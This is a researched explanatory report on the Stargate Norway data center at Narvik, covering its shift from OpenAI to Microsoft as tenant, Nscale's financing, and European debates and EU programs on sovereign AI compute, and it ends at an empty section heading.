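# Stargate Norway and the dispute over sovereign AI compute in Europe

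## The Narvik data center and its change of tenant

Stargate Norway was a plan for a large AI data center outside Narvik, a Norwegian port town above the Arctic Circle. Three companies announced it on July 31, 2025: OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT; Nscale, a London company that builds data centers and rents out the chips in them; and Aker, a Norwegian industrial investment company. It was to be OpenAI's first data center project in Europe. In April 2026 Microsoft signed a contract for the capacity Nscale had intended for OpenAI, and the project lost the Stargate name. Construction continued, and contractors expect to finish in 2027.

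The project matters beyond Narvik because its promoters offered it as "sovereign" computing capacity for Europe. Compute means the specialized chips that train and run AI models and the data centers that house and power them. Sovereign compute is compute that a state can rely on and govern, but Europeans disagree about whether that requires a location on home soil, a European owner, protection from foreign law, or all three. The Narvik site was on European soil and, on paper, had European owners, but its customer and chips were American from the beginning. When the customer changed, the companies arranged the change among themselves, which makes the site a useful test of how much say a country gets by hosting a data center.

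### Megawatts, neoclouds and tenants

The industry states the size of a data center in megawatts (MW), the electrical power it can draw, because power limits how many chips can run at once. Cooling and other equipment use some of that power, so the power available to the computing hardware, called IT power, is lower than the capacity of the grid connection. The first stage at Narvik is 230 MW. Viseth (2026), in *Dette burde vært sommerens store nyhet*, puts TikTok's data center at Hamar at 150 MW, the first stage of Google's at Skien at 240 MW, Norway's largest power plant at 1,200 MW and the country's record consumption at about 25,000 MW. At full load, the first stage at Narvik would use a little under 1 percent of Norway's peak demand. That is large for Norway but much smaller than the world's biggest sites. Viseth counted five of around 1,000 MW, all in the United States.

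Nscale is a neocloud, a company that builds data centers mainly to rent out AI chips. It grew out of Arkon Energy, a cryptocurrency miner in Melbourne, according to The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO*. A neocloud pays for land, buildings and chips long before it collects rent, so it borrows, and its lenders want to know who will pay the rent. The anchor tenant, or main customer, is therefore important because its long contract makes a data center financeable. Company statements often call this customer an "offtaker", a term from the energy business.

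A data center like this involves five roles that are easy to confuse. The host state makes the law and grants permits and grid access. The owner holds the buildings and often the chips. The operator runs the site day to day. The tenant rents the computing capacity and decides what to run on it. The chip supplier, here the American company Nvidia, sells the processors.

Norway has so far had the same powers over the Narvik site as it would over any large factory. When municipal politicians agreed to study a seawater cooling plant, they required Nscale to document how the warmed water would affect marine life, according to Digi.no's *Ja til sjøvannskjøling av datasenter i Bjerkvik*. In September 2026, the Norwegian energy regulator, NVE, warned Nscale of a fine for starting construction without a compulsory analysis of how others might use the waste heat, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *NVE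 gir Nscale varsel om tvangsmulkt* (2026).

### The plan of July 2025

In the joint announcement, Nscale (2025) said the site was planned to have 230 MW of capacity and that the partners hoped to add 290 MW later. They aimed to have 100,000 Nvidia GPUs (the graphics processors that do most AI computing) there by the end of 2026. Nscale would design and build the site at Kvandal, just outside Narvik, and a 50/50 joint venture between Nscale and Aker would own it.

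The two partners had committed about $1 billion to a first phase of only 20 MW, less than a tenth of the full 230 MW. This included at least $250 million of equity, which they would contribute equally. At the same price per megawatt, the full 230 MW would cost more than $11 billion. Nscale said openly that the site could grow tenfold as customers signed contracts.

OpenAI's commitment was even looser. Nscale's text and OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* both say that OpenAI "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", which does not imply a signed contract. OpenAI would have the option to take more capacity over time under OpenAI for Countries, its program of partnerships with governments. The press described a firmer commitment, with Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Launches Stargate in Europe With Norwegian Deal* (2025) saying in its first line that OpenAI "has agreed to be an anchor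 customer". The partners also promised priority access for Norwegian startups and researchers, and expected to offer surplus capacity to public and private users in Britain, the Nordic countries and the rest of northern Europe.

The main reason for building in Narvik is cheap electricity. The region has plenty of hydropower, little local demand and few lines to carry the surplus away, so local buyers pay well below the European average. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026), a profile from a research group that tracks large data centers, gives a price of 4 to 5 cents per unit, against up to 10 elsewhere in Europe. The cool climate also lowers the cost of cooling. Øyvind Eriksen, Aker's chief executive, placed the project in a Norwegian tradition of using hydropower to make aluminium and fertilizer. Aker also had the land. In September 2025 it agreed to invest $285 million in Nscale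 for a 9.3 percent stake, partly in cash and partly by contributing the site, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025).

### From OpenAI to Microsoft

Microsoft came to Narvik well before OpenAI dropped out. Nscale dates the joint venture's first agreement with Microsoft to September 2025, two months after the Stargate announcement. The five-year contract is worth $6.2 billion. The research firm Sacra puts it at 52,000 GPUs, though that figure is secondhand. When the joint venture deal formally closed that autumn, Aker already described Microsoft's contract as the venture's anchor, with the Stargate project alongside it. By November, Nscale and Aker had secured 230 MW of grid capacity and reserved part of it for Microsoft, according to *Aker ASA posts strong Q3 results, expands AI and real estate investments*, so OpenAI's interest by then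 can only have concerned the remainder.

On March 9, 2026, Aker (2026) told the Oslo stock exchange that it would transfer its half of the joint venture to Nscale in return for shares, and invest another $350 million in cash. The deal was part of a funding round that valued Nscale at about $14.6 billion. It made Aker the largest shareholder, with an expected 27.3 percent of the share capital, or 23.9 percent if shares that could still be issued through options and similar rights are counted. Aker thus swapped direct ownership of half a Norwegian data center for a minority stake in a British company with projects on several continents, and no Norwegian company now directly owns any part of the Narvik campus. But Eriksen, who is also vice chair of Nscale's board, said the stake would support continued development in Norway.

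On April 9, 2026, OpenAI paused Stargate UK, a sister project that also depended on renting Nvidia chips from Nscale, and blamed energy prices and the regulatory environment. Five days later Nscale (2026) announced that Microsoft would take more than 30,000 additional GPUs at Narvik, from Nvidia's new Rubin generation, for delivery in 2027. Nscale alone would manage the project. The announcement did not mention priority access for Norwegian researchers. Nscale's standard description of its infrastructure also changed from "sovereign-grade" in July 2025 to "enterprise-grade" in April 2026.

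OpenAI had been in talks for capacity at the campus but never concluded an agreement with Nscale, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying, "We are moving ahead with our plans in Norway", and adding that OpenAI would work with Microsoft to get computing power there, as it does in other countries. The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI never became Nscale's tenant but may yet use machines that Microsoft rents. The spokesperson gave no quantity or date, and OpenAI would not tell ITPro whether its reasons for pausing the British project also applied in Norway.

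Some Norwegian coverage still names OpenAI as the customer at Kvandal. Fenstad (2026) did so on September 2, 2026, in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*. This is wrong, and the best evidence is Aker's own reporting. Aker is a listed company with a legal duty to inform the market, and Nscale is its second-largest asset. In its first-quarter release of May 8, Aker (2026) wrote that the Microsoft contract replaced the earlier letter of intent with OpenAI. A letter of intent records two parties' hope to sign a contract but does not normally bind them to do so. The accompanying slides, Aker's *First Quarter Results 2026* (2026), describe the initial 230 MW as "now fully contracted", so no capacity is left for OpenAI as a direct tenant in the first stage.

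Nscale and Nordkraft, a regional energy group, have formed a company called Nordscale Operations to manage the Narvik facilities, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV*.

| Role | Plan of July 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | Norway | Norway |
| Owner | Nscale and Aker, half each | Nscale, with Aker as a major shareholder |
| Operator | Nscale, as designer and builder | Nscale, with Nordkraft through Nordscale Operations |
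| Tenant | OpenAI, by letter of intent | Microsoft, by contract |
| Chip supplier | Nvidia | Nvidia |

### Construction and money at the end of 2026

Epoch AI studied a satellite image from July 5, 2026, and found three buildings under construction and none in operation. The first building's cooling equipment appeared complete. Epoch projected that two of the buildings would be operating by the end of December, with 92 MW of IT power and as much computing capacity as 265,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip commonly used to compare capacity.

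That projection looks early. Fenstad reported that the building contractor, Hent, has contracts for three buildings totaling 100 MW and plans to finish in 2027. *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* (Valle, 2026) also gave 2027 for the first data center at Narvik, and Nscale's own date for the new Rubin chips is also 2027. Some machines may start up before then, but the site is unlikely to be fully working by New Year.

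The bank money also covers about half of the first stage. In May 2026 Nscale (2026) announced $790 million in loans from four banks and Eksfin, Norway's state export finance agency. The lenders may add another $790 million for a further 115 MW but have not committed to it. In *Latham Advises on Nscale’s US$790 Million Norway Data Center Financing* (2026), Latham & Watkins, the law firm that advised Nscale, described the loans as financing for a 108 MW data center. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of 92 MW at $3.5 billion, more than four times the loans. Nscale or other lenders will have to provide much of the difference.

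Nscale is also short of money for what it has promised. It filed for a New York stock market listing on September 18, 2026. *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the filing showed revenue of $140.6 million and a net loss of $1.02 billion for the first half of the year. Customers had signed contracts worth $103.4 billion, up to $88.4 billion from Microsoft and the American AI developer Anthropic. An amended filing in November put the nine-month loss at an estimated $1.69 billion and debt at $5.52 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026). News broke in early December that Nscale had postponed the listing to 2027. Management had hoped for a valuation above $30 billion, but investors had suggested $16 to $19 billion, according to Eastmoney's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年* (2026). By then, the company had withdrawn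 its earlier assurance that it had enough money for the next twelve months.

Microsoft has been pulling back from Nscale elsewhere. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had left a planned data center at Loughton in Essex, which Britain's then prime minister, Keir Starmer, had called the country's largest sovereign AI data center. The problem there was the grid connection. *Nscale’s £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays* (Pratty, 2026) reported in July that the 90 MW connection would not be ready for the planned opening in 2027, and British media later reported that power might not arrive until the 2030s. In November Microsoft also declined an option, worth tens of billions of dollars, to more than double its contract at Nscale's Texas site, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (Seglsten, 2026).

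Neither decision appears to affect Narvik. Microsoft said that the Essex withdrawal "relates to a single site", and Nscale said its other contracts were unaffected, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026). Both companies have an interest in sounding calm, as does Eriksen, whose view is reported in Tech.eu's *Microsoft "minor contract" loss, says Nscale key investor* (2026). But the facts of the two cases support them. The Essex deal failed because the site lacked a grid connection, which Narvik has. In Texas, Microsoft turned down an expansion but kept the contract it had already signed.

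One report, Eastmoney's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年* (2026), links the late listing to construction problems in Norway but does not name the site. It is more likely to be Glomfjord, another Nscale site in northern Norway, than Narvik. Glomfjord is about six months behind schedule after a transformer fire and cooling leaks, with 6.4 of 30 MW in service, according to ServerNews' *Сдача ЦОД Nscale в норвежском Глом-фьорде отложена на полгода* (2026). The greater danger to Narvik is that Nscale will run out of money before the campus is complete.

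The project is behind the schedule announced in July 2025 and, so far, about half its advertised size. The target was 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026. Nscale had about 25,000 running across all its data centers that autumn, and Narvik had none when the satellite passed over in July. If Sacra's figure is right, however, Microsoft's two contracts cover more than 82,000 GPUs, most of the original target. The additional 290 MW has no announced customer. Meanwhile, Nscale has other Norwegian projects waiting in the grid queue, including 140 MW at Ballangsleira, also in Narvik municipality, and up to 1,000 MW at Hemnes, farther south. Valle reported that Hemnes can get its power only if other applicants drop out of the queue.

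## The case for hosting American-led computing capacity

The main argument for inviting an American company to anchor a European data center is that Europe wants to use more AI than its own computers can run, and companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft can pay for new capacity now. In the joint announcement of Stargate Norway, which Nscale published, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the site would drive progress "for Europe, in Europe". Josh Payne, who runs Nscale, called sovereign infrastructure "essential to remain competitive". Karianne Tung, Norway's digitalisation minister, laid the foundation stone in November 2025. She argued that data centers in Norway let the country produce critical digital services at home instead of abroad, according to UiT, the Arctic University of Norway.

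Before OpenAI became involved, Aker's chief executive, Eriksen, had promoted the same 230 MW as a source of "industrial development, job creation, and export revenues", according to the trade site Datacenter Forum. OpenAI added a political argument through its program for governments.

### The terms of OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries on May 7, 2025, as part of Stargate, its plan to build up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States. It aimed for ten projects in a first phase. The published terms had five parts:

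- OpenAI would help build data centers in the partner country, to support "the sovereignty of a country's data".
- Citizens would get a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, for uses such as health care, education and public services.
- OpenAI would keep improving the security of its models, including the physical security of the data centers that run them.
- OpenAI and local investors would together finance a national fund for startups.
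- The partner country would invest in the wider Stargate project, and so in "continued US-led AI leadership".

Partner countries would also help pay for the infrastructure they host, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI*.

Norway got only the first item, a data center. OpenAI said in its Norwegian announcement that it would talk to officials about further cooperation, but it announced no national ChatGPT, no startup fund and no Norwegian investment in American sites. It named Nscale and Aker as partners, so the program's first European deal was among companies, although the program was designed for countries.

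OpenAI addressed the offer to governments that would "prefer to build on democratic AI rails", meaning the chips, data centers and models on which others build their own services. It used "democratic AI" to mean that people are free to choose how they use AI, that governments cannot use it to amass control, and that companies compete in a free market. OpenAI drew the contrast with China more bluntly in *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025), a paper that opens with an appeal to Europe, where it said it wanted the world's AI to rest on "American rather than PRC technology". If those are the only two choices, a European government gives up little by taking the American one. The argument is weaker for a government that thinks it could buy or build a European system.

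The US government also has a role in the program. OpenAI promised to act "in coordination with the US government", which can restrict exports of advanced technology. Axios reported that the company and the government would decide together where OpenAI's technology could go.

### Local data, American models

The last of three principles in OpenAI's paper on the program's security is to "Maintain the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America". This can still be compatible with the promise of sovereignty if sovereignty means control over data, because a model can be trained in one country and run in another. A model that OpenAI trained in Texas could process an Oslo hospital's records in Norway. When OpenAI announced a British version of the project, it described this kind of arrangement, in which its models would run on British machines for public services, finance or national security,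 "where jurisdiction matters".

OpenAI would keep control of its models, and nobody would get access to them or to its information systems without its direct approval. It would also assess the risks before each deployment, and it warned that some advanced models might be unsuitable for some locations. This caution is reasonable because a company cannot recall a stolen model, and every additional data center is another place from which to steal one. But the host government has no vote in these decisions. OpenAI did not guarantee a partner country its newest model, or continued use of an older one, in either the launch text or the security paper.

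### The argument applied to Narvik

Promoters argue that Europe lacks compute and that a large tenant makes it possible to finance a new data center. They say a domestic site keeps data under local law, gives local users computing capacity, and creates jobs.

Narvik would certainly add computing capacity. Its first stage would draw nearly as much power as all of Norway's existing data centers combined, according to *Inside the AI Boom's Arctic Outpost*, a TIME report (Perrigo, 2026). But that capacity need not serve people nearby. OpenAI advertised its planned site in Abu Dhabi as able to serve users up to 2,000 miles away. Microsoft, which decides whom the Narvik chips serve, could use them for customers in London as easily as for customers in Oslo.

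The financing claim is the strongest part of the case. An analyst at the research firm Bernstein told Perrigo that the original plan would have cost more than $10 billion, and Nscale said that chips account for 60 to 80 percent of the total cost. Nscale is betting that its first contracts with large technology companies, which last five years on average, will cover most or all of the up-front cost of its sites. Very few Norwegian customers could sign a contract of that size. The timing at Narvik also fits the argument, since the loans came a month after Microsoft took the rest of the first stage.

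Norway is also exposed if the bet fails. In *Spår børskrasj for KI-sentre som bygges på gigantgjeld* (Osgjerd and Strøm, 2026), Gaute Eie, investment director at the Norwegian fund manager Eika Kapitalforvaltning, compared the boom to the dot-com bubble of 2000 and said that stock market investors feared a domino effect. A European company or a group of public bodies could also serve as the large tenant if it had the money and enough work for the chips, so the need for such a tenant is not in itself a reason to choose an American one.

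The promoters are right that local law applies to a data centre in Narvik. Norwegian courts and inspectors have authority over the building, and Norway applies much of EU market law through the European Economic Area. Kristine Dahl Steidel, who heads Microsoft Norway, said the company was investing there partly to "store data on Norwegian soil". Norwegian users benefit from this only if Microsoft runs their work at Narvik, and US law can still apply to data that an American company holds abroad.

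### What became of priority access

The promise of priority access for Norwegian startups and researchers was vague from the start. In the joint announcement, Aker and Nscale "will also offer priority access", while in OpenAI's own text they "will also work to provide" it. Both versions made Aker and Nscale responsible, not OpenAI. The partners did not say how many chips they would set aside, what users would pay, who would choose among applicants or when access would begin.

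There is no sign that the promise became an allocation of computing time. Microsoft has since taken the whole first stage, so Nscale has no spare capacity there. Norwegian users might get access when Microsoft's contracts run out, because Nscale plans to rent its chips on the open market after that. By then the chips will be several years old, and Norwegians will be competing with other customers for them.

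The firmest local commitment is funding for the university, UiT. In November 2025 Aker Nscale, the joint venture that then owned the site, agreed to pay UiT 100 million Norwegian kroner over ten years, starting in January 2026. UiT is to set up an innovation center in Narvik to help startups and established firms get access to advanced technology, and a research center to bring together its work on AI. UiT called the agreement its largest ever with a private company.

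This commitment appears to have survived both the change of tenant and Nscale's takeover of the joint venture. Perrigo reported in June 2026 that Lars Norman Andersen, Narvik's chief administrator, praised Nscale for supporting a new technical curriculum at a local university. But UiT's 100 million kroner is only about 0.15 percent of Microsoft's investment, which the university put at 66 billion kroner, roughly the value of Microsoft's first rental contract. The university's money pays for people and training, and the announcement included no computing time.

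OpenAI had considered more generous arrangements for host communities. In *Ideas to Power Democratic AI*, which dealt mostly with American sites, OpenAI suggested grants of computing time for local researchers and startups. It also proposed locally governed trusts that would share in a project's profits, citing the fund Alaska uses to share oil revenue with residents. Neither idea appeared in the Norwegian announcement.

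### Jobs, power and the council

Andersen expects the campus to create 200 jobs, which is less than one job per megawatt of the first stage and, at a cost of $10 billion, about $50 million per job. Construction employs more people for a shorter time. About 350 were on site in March 2026, and Perrigo reported that the number should reach at least 1,500 within months. Jan Jahren, head of the building contractor's parent company, promised work for suppliers around Narvik, according to Fenstad.

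Supporters reply that the power had no better use. According to Nordkraft's *Salg av Aker Narvik-aksjer gir tilleggsutbytte for eierne* (2025), the regional power company began preparing land for data centers in 2018 to bring industry to the energy instead of exporting electricity that created jobs in neighboring countries. With Aker, it later courted ammonia and hydrogen producers, then returned to data centers. When Perrigo visited a nearby 60 MW hydropower plant, its turbine was idle because prices were too low. Torkjell Lund, the site manager and a Narvik native, said it was "obviously beneficial" to use the electricity locally rather than send it to London or Stockholm.

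That reply was more convincing when the region had a large power surplus. Norway's grid operator told TIME that the region had about 1,000 MW to spare, and the full 520 MW campus would use about half of that. Arne O. Holm, a commentator at the newspaper High North News, objects that other businesses in northern Norway have since learned they will get no new power. In *Data Centre*, Holm also mocks Tung's claim that the campus would protect "our national security", since the campus's largest owner lives in Switzerland and its tenant is American. Katarzyna Zysk, a professor at the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, told Perrigo that such sites would be "ideal targets" in a war with Russia.

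Households may also pay more. An analyst at the energy data company Volue Insight expects electricity prices in northern Norway to double within two or three years, partly because of data centers and partly because a run of wet years will end. Lars Haltbrekken, a member of parliament for the Socialist Left Party, complains that developers need only local permits. His party backed a failed bill to let the government block data centers. In June 2026, however, the party's member on Narvik's planning committee joined an 8 to 0 vote to proceed with planning for the cooling plant, according to municipal minutes (Narvik kommune, 2026). The committee wanted connection points for future use of the waste heat. Digi.no reported that the municipality also required Nscale to replace Eventyrskogen, a wood where local people play and walk, if construction damages it.

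The council's first look at the project was less open. Klassekampen's *Tek-herrenes norske eventyr* (2025) describes an extraordinary meeting that councillors attended knowing only that it concerned an "industrial investment". They had to sign a confidentiality agreement and hand back all the papers afterwards. In the project's defense, a listed company like Aker must keep market-sensitive plans confidential until it can publish them to everyone. The intended use of the land was also already public. According to a later planning document from Narvik kommune, the council had adopted a zoning plan for a data center at Bjerkvik in April 2021. But residents could not learn from that plan which companies would come four years later, or what they would offer in return for the power.

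Narvik municipality also stands to gain financially because it owns 35.6 percent of Nordkraft, which sold its share of the site in October 2025. Nordkraft then proposed an extra dividend of 125 million kroner, of which Narvik would receive about 44 million. Higher electricity prices would also help Nordkraft, so the council has reasons to welcome the campus that households paying those prices do not share. This local benefit comes from owning part of the power company and the land, not from any promise OpenAI made.

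### Abu Dhabi, Britain and the program in late 2026

OpenAI made the same basic offer elsewhere on very different terms.

| | Norway | United Arab Emirates | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | July 2025 | May 2025 | September 2025 |
| Planned size | 230 MW, possibly 520 MW | 1,000 MW, with 200 MW due in 2026 | Up to 8,000 GPUs, possibly 31,000 |
| OpenAI's commitment | "Welcomes the opportunity" to rent | Agreement with five partner companies | "Will explore" renting |
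| Host government's part | Talks on cooperation | Investment in US Stargate sites; ChatGPT nationwide | General memorandum on AI |

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* shows that the Emirates came closest to getting everything on offer to host countries. They got the largest site and paid for it partly by investing in American infrastructure. OpenAI presented the deal as the start of a "democratically powered AI network", although hereditary rulers govern the country. Whether a project counts as democratic seems to depend more on the host country's alignment with the United States than on its system of government.

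Britain's case was closer to Norway's. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) stressed sovereign capacity for sensitive work, but the company promised only to explore renting the chips, and it paused the project seven months later. In both countries OpenAI could leave before signing a lease, and neither government had a contract requiring it to stay.

OpenAI for Countries has since put more weight on getting people to use AI. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who now heads the program, argued for this in OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (January 2026). The "overhang" is the gap between what AI can do and what most people use it for, and Osborne warned that countries slow to adopt AI could fall behind permanently. OpenAI had already made deals to promote adoption, including one to bring ChatGPT into Estonian secondary schools, and these cost far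 less than data centers.

The November 17, 2026 agreement with Chile follows this pattern. OpenAI and the Chilean government plan to train civil servants, promote AI in public administration and help startups, with support from a US Commerce Department export program. The memorandum is not binding and specifies no investment, according to *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026).

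## The case for capacity under European control

The opposing view is that Europe should own, or at least publicly direct, the computing capacity it depends on. The European Commission makes the official case in its draft law, the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Three non-European companies hold over 70 percent of Europe's market for cloud services, or computing rented over the internet. European providers' share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has not recovered. The Commission warns that foreign laws could force the big providers to hand over data, and that a decision made abroad could interrupt services Europeans rely on. It agrees with Narvik's promoters that Europe has too few data centers. The promoters propose a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies, as the solution, but the Commission considers reliance on hyperscalers part of the problem.

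The European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter on behalf of more than 3,000 AI companies, supports large new computing sites so that European businesses and researchers do not depend solely on foreign providers. The companies have a stake in this because they compete with American firms and would be customers of the new sites.

In Norway the argument is more about who owns the site. Viseth compares it to the fight over wind power, in which opponents objected to ownership by German pension funds and through chains of companies leading to tax havens. Norwegian power companies now own eight of the ten largest wind farms, and data centers now face the same criticism. Nscale's holding company is in the Netherlands, while Google holds its Norwegian business through Ireland. The far-left Red Party has already taken up the cause.

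The comparison with wind power is imperfect because a wind farm supplies the same electricity whoever owns it, while a data center's tenant decides what its chips do. If a Norwegian power company bought the Narvik campus, Microsoft would still be its tenant until the contracts ran out. Advocates of European control therefore need a way to influence how a site is used as well as who owns it, and the EU has tried to gain that influence mainly by acting as a customer.

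### AI factories and gigafactories

The EU's program is based on the AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, which covers computing infrastructure, data, skills, AI development and adoption, and simpler regulation. For computing, the plan relies on AI factories, which exist or are being set up, and on much larger AI gigafactories, which do not exist yet.

An AI factory is a public center, built around a supercomputer, that gives startups and small companies free support. The EU and participating countries pool money for supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which oversees 19 AI factories and 13 smaller "antennas", according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The most powerful factory uses JUPITER, a German supercomputer equivalent to about 24,000 H100 chips.

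A gigafactory would have at least three times as much capacity. Digital Watch's *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories* traces the idea to InvestAI, a February 2025 plan to raise €20 billion for such sites. An informal call for interest drew 77 proposals, and ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, calling the computing power a "strategic necessity". EuroHPC opened the formal competition on July 30, 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) set the following terms, with chips counted as H100 equivalents.

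| | Medium gigafactory | Large gigafactory |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips, full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Maximum EU money, both phases | €500 million | €1 billion |

These minimums are low compared with Narvik's computing capacity. Epoch AI puts the first two buildings there at 265,000 H100 equivalents, more than twice the minimum for a large gigafactory and almost half the minimum for all seven combined. Bidders may well exceed the minimums, since a large gigafactory should eventually have at least 150 MW for its computing equipment, compared with 92 MW in those two buildings.

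A consortium of companies and other partners, rather than the EU or national governments, will build each gigafactory and must raise the money for it, which EuroHPC puts at €4 to €5 billion or more. The EU and the participating states then commit to buying computing time for five years at a price agreed in advance. This makes them an anchor customer, like Microsoft at Narvik but smaller. The EU's payments cannot exceed 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, and the states must at least match them, so public money will normally cover at most about a third of the cost of that equipment and none of the cost of the building.

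The public gets a guaranteed share of computing time for its money. In the first phase, 40 to 50 percent of what it buys will be ready-to-use AI services for public administrations and small companies, and the rest will be computing for researchers and developers. If a public user needs a very large block of chips at once, for instance to train a major model, the consortium must make its best effort to provide it.

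### Who may own and use a gigafactory

Each gigafactory must be in an EU member state, and the company that hosts it must be established there. A coordinator must lead the consortium in practice as well as on paper, and EU entities or citizens must control that coordinator. Other members can come from a long list of countries, including Norway, Britain and the United States.

A public governance body will oversee each site. Substantial changes in ownership will need its approval, as will access agreements with foreign entities that might raise concerns about Europe's security or autonomy. Narvik had no such body. Under these rules, Aker would have needed permission to transfer its half of the joint venture to Nscale, and Microsoft might have needed permission to rent capacity there.

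The rules also make a large exception for anchor customers, such as hyperscalers, that rent capacity in a gigafactory. EuroHPC JU says these customers "may maintain operational autonomy" over their part and need not meet the general sovereignty conditions. They are still screened as users, and the consortium must plan to widen its customer base over time. But a gigafactory could open with a European coordinator, an American main tenant and American chips, which is close to what Narvik was supposed to be. The main differences would be the public's reserved computing time and its power of approval.

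### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on June 3, 2026. According to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* summary, one of the act's goals is to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years, partly by making permits easier to get in designated "acceleration zones".

The more disputed part of the Act covers what governments buy. It would set four levels of protection from foreign control for cloud services. Each member state would assess which level each public task needs, and public bodies would have to buy services that meet it. Jones Day's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, says this has "immediate and material implications" for American hyperscalers.

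In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Zuzanna Warso, of the think tank Open Future, and Kristina Irion say they think the Act would probably preserve the status quo. About 70 percent of public-sector activity would fall at the lowest sovereignty level. The second level still allows "sovereign cloud" services that involve American hyperscalers. The third generally excludes foreign control, but the Commission could later exempt countries it recognizes as associates. The sovereignty assessment covers software but not hardware.

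Both readings may be right, since American companies could face a lot of new paperwork and still keep most of the market. The four levels would not have changed much at Narvik, because they govern which cloud services public bodies buy, and Microsoft could go on renting the campus to serve private customers.

The Act is still a proposal and needs the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments. In November 2026, members of the Parliament were calling for it to give Europe more control over essential technologies, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). The objections come mostly from parties outside the EU that consider the Act discriminatory, according to European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026).

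### Norway's place in the EU program

Norway is not an EU member, but it belongs to EuroHPC and helped pay for LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland. Norwegian companies may join a gigafactory consortium, and gigafactories are to serve users based in any EuroHPC country. The Norwegian government can also buy computing time from the winning consortia if it commits money to the joint purchase.

Norway cannot host a gigafactory under the EU program, because the site has to be in the EU. Narvik's promoters called their project an "AI gigafactory", but it was never part of that program. Aker, as a Norwegian company, could not have served as coordinator either. The Cloud and AI Development Act may affect Norway more directly. The Commission marked the draft as relevant to the European Economic Area (EEA), so if it passes, Norway and the EU will have to decide whether to add it to the EEA agreement.

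### Norwegian policy and the state's leverage

Norwegian governments have tried to attract data centers since at least 2018, when a national strategy presented the country as a "data center nation", but the state has built little AI capacity of its own. The national supercomputer, Olivia, which opened in 2025, has about 300 AI chips, less than 0.5% of the number covered by Microsoft's reported contracts at Narvik. It is useful for research but much too small to replace a commercial cloud.

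Control over the grid should be the state's best source of leverage, because developers want far more power than is available. Viseth reports that Nscale alone has applied for 1,800 MW in Norway, which would use nearly 9 percent of the country's electricity. Google wants another 1,440 MW and the Norwegian company Bulk Infrastructure 1,120 MW. Viseth does not expect Nscale to get all it has asked for. The government could in principle give priority to developers who set aside computing time for Norwegian users.

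Competition between places works against this. A politician in Hamar told Viseth that the town had accepted TikTok's data center because it might otherwise have gone to nearby Raufoss and used up capacity on the same grid. Stian Jenssen, who runs Nscale's Scandinavian business, similarly argues that if Norway does not use the capacity, the economic benefit could go to Sweden. A single municipality can do little about this competition, but a national rule would at least stop Norwegian towns from underbidding each other.

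The waste-heat case shows how the existing rules work. The developer of any data center over 2 MW must get a heat analysis approved before construction starts. Nscale left this analysis out, although Narvik's first stage is 115 times that size. Hundreds of people were already working on the site when NVE, the energy regulator, notified Nscale in the summer of 2026 that the analysis was missing. On September 29, NVE ordered the company to deliver it by November 15 and warned of a fine if it did not, Teknisk Ukeblad reported. Inga Nordberg, a director at NVE, called the omission serious and a breach of the Energy Act.

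The regulator, NVE, can require Nscale to produce a study, and a fine may speed this up. But the law deals with heat, and Nscale could comply fully without telling NVE anything about what Microsoft runs on the chips.

The state has also put money into Narvik through its export finance agency, Eksfin, one of the lenders behind the $790 million loan. Nscale (2026) named Eksfin as a lead arranger but did not publish its share or mention any conditions on who may use the site. Eksfin had previously backed the Lefdal Mine data center, in 2023, with a guarantee that Digi.no put at 727 million kroner.

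A lender can attach conditions to a loan, so Eksfin could have asked for some computing time for Norwegian researchers. But its mission is to promote Norwegian exports, and computing power counts as an export when it is sold to a foreign company, not when it is reserved for Norwegians. Once Eksfin has lent the money, it also has a reason to want Microsoft to stay, because Nscale needs Microsoft's rent to repay the loan.

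The government has one stronger power: under the Security Act, it can stop transactions that threaten national security. It did so in 2021, when it blocked the sale of the manufacturer Bergen Engines to a Russian-controlled company. This power can keep out a hostile buyer, but it would be hard to use against a large company from an allied country, and it cannot secure computing time for anyone. None of these powers, and nothing made public about the loan, gives Norway a routine say over who uses the Narvik campus.

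### Cost, delay, demand and chips

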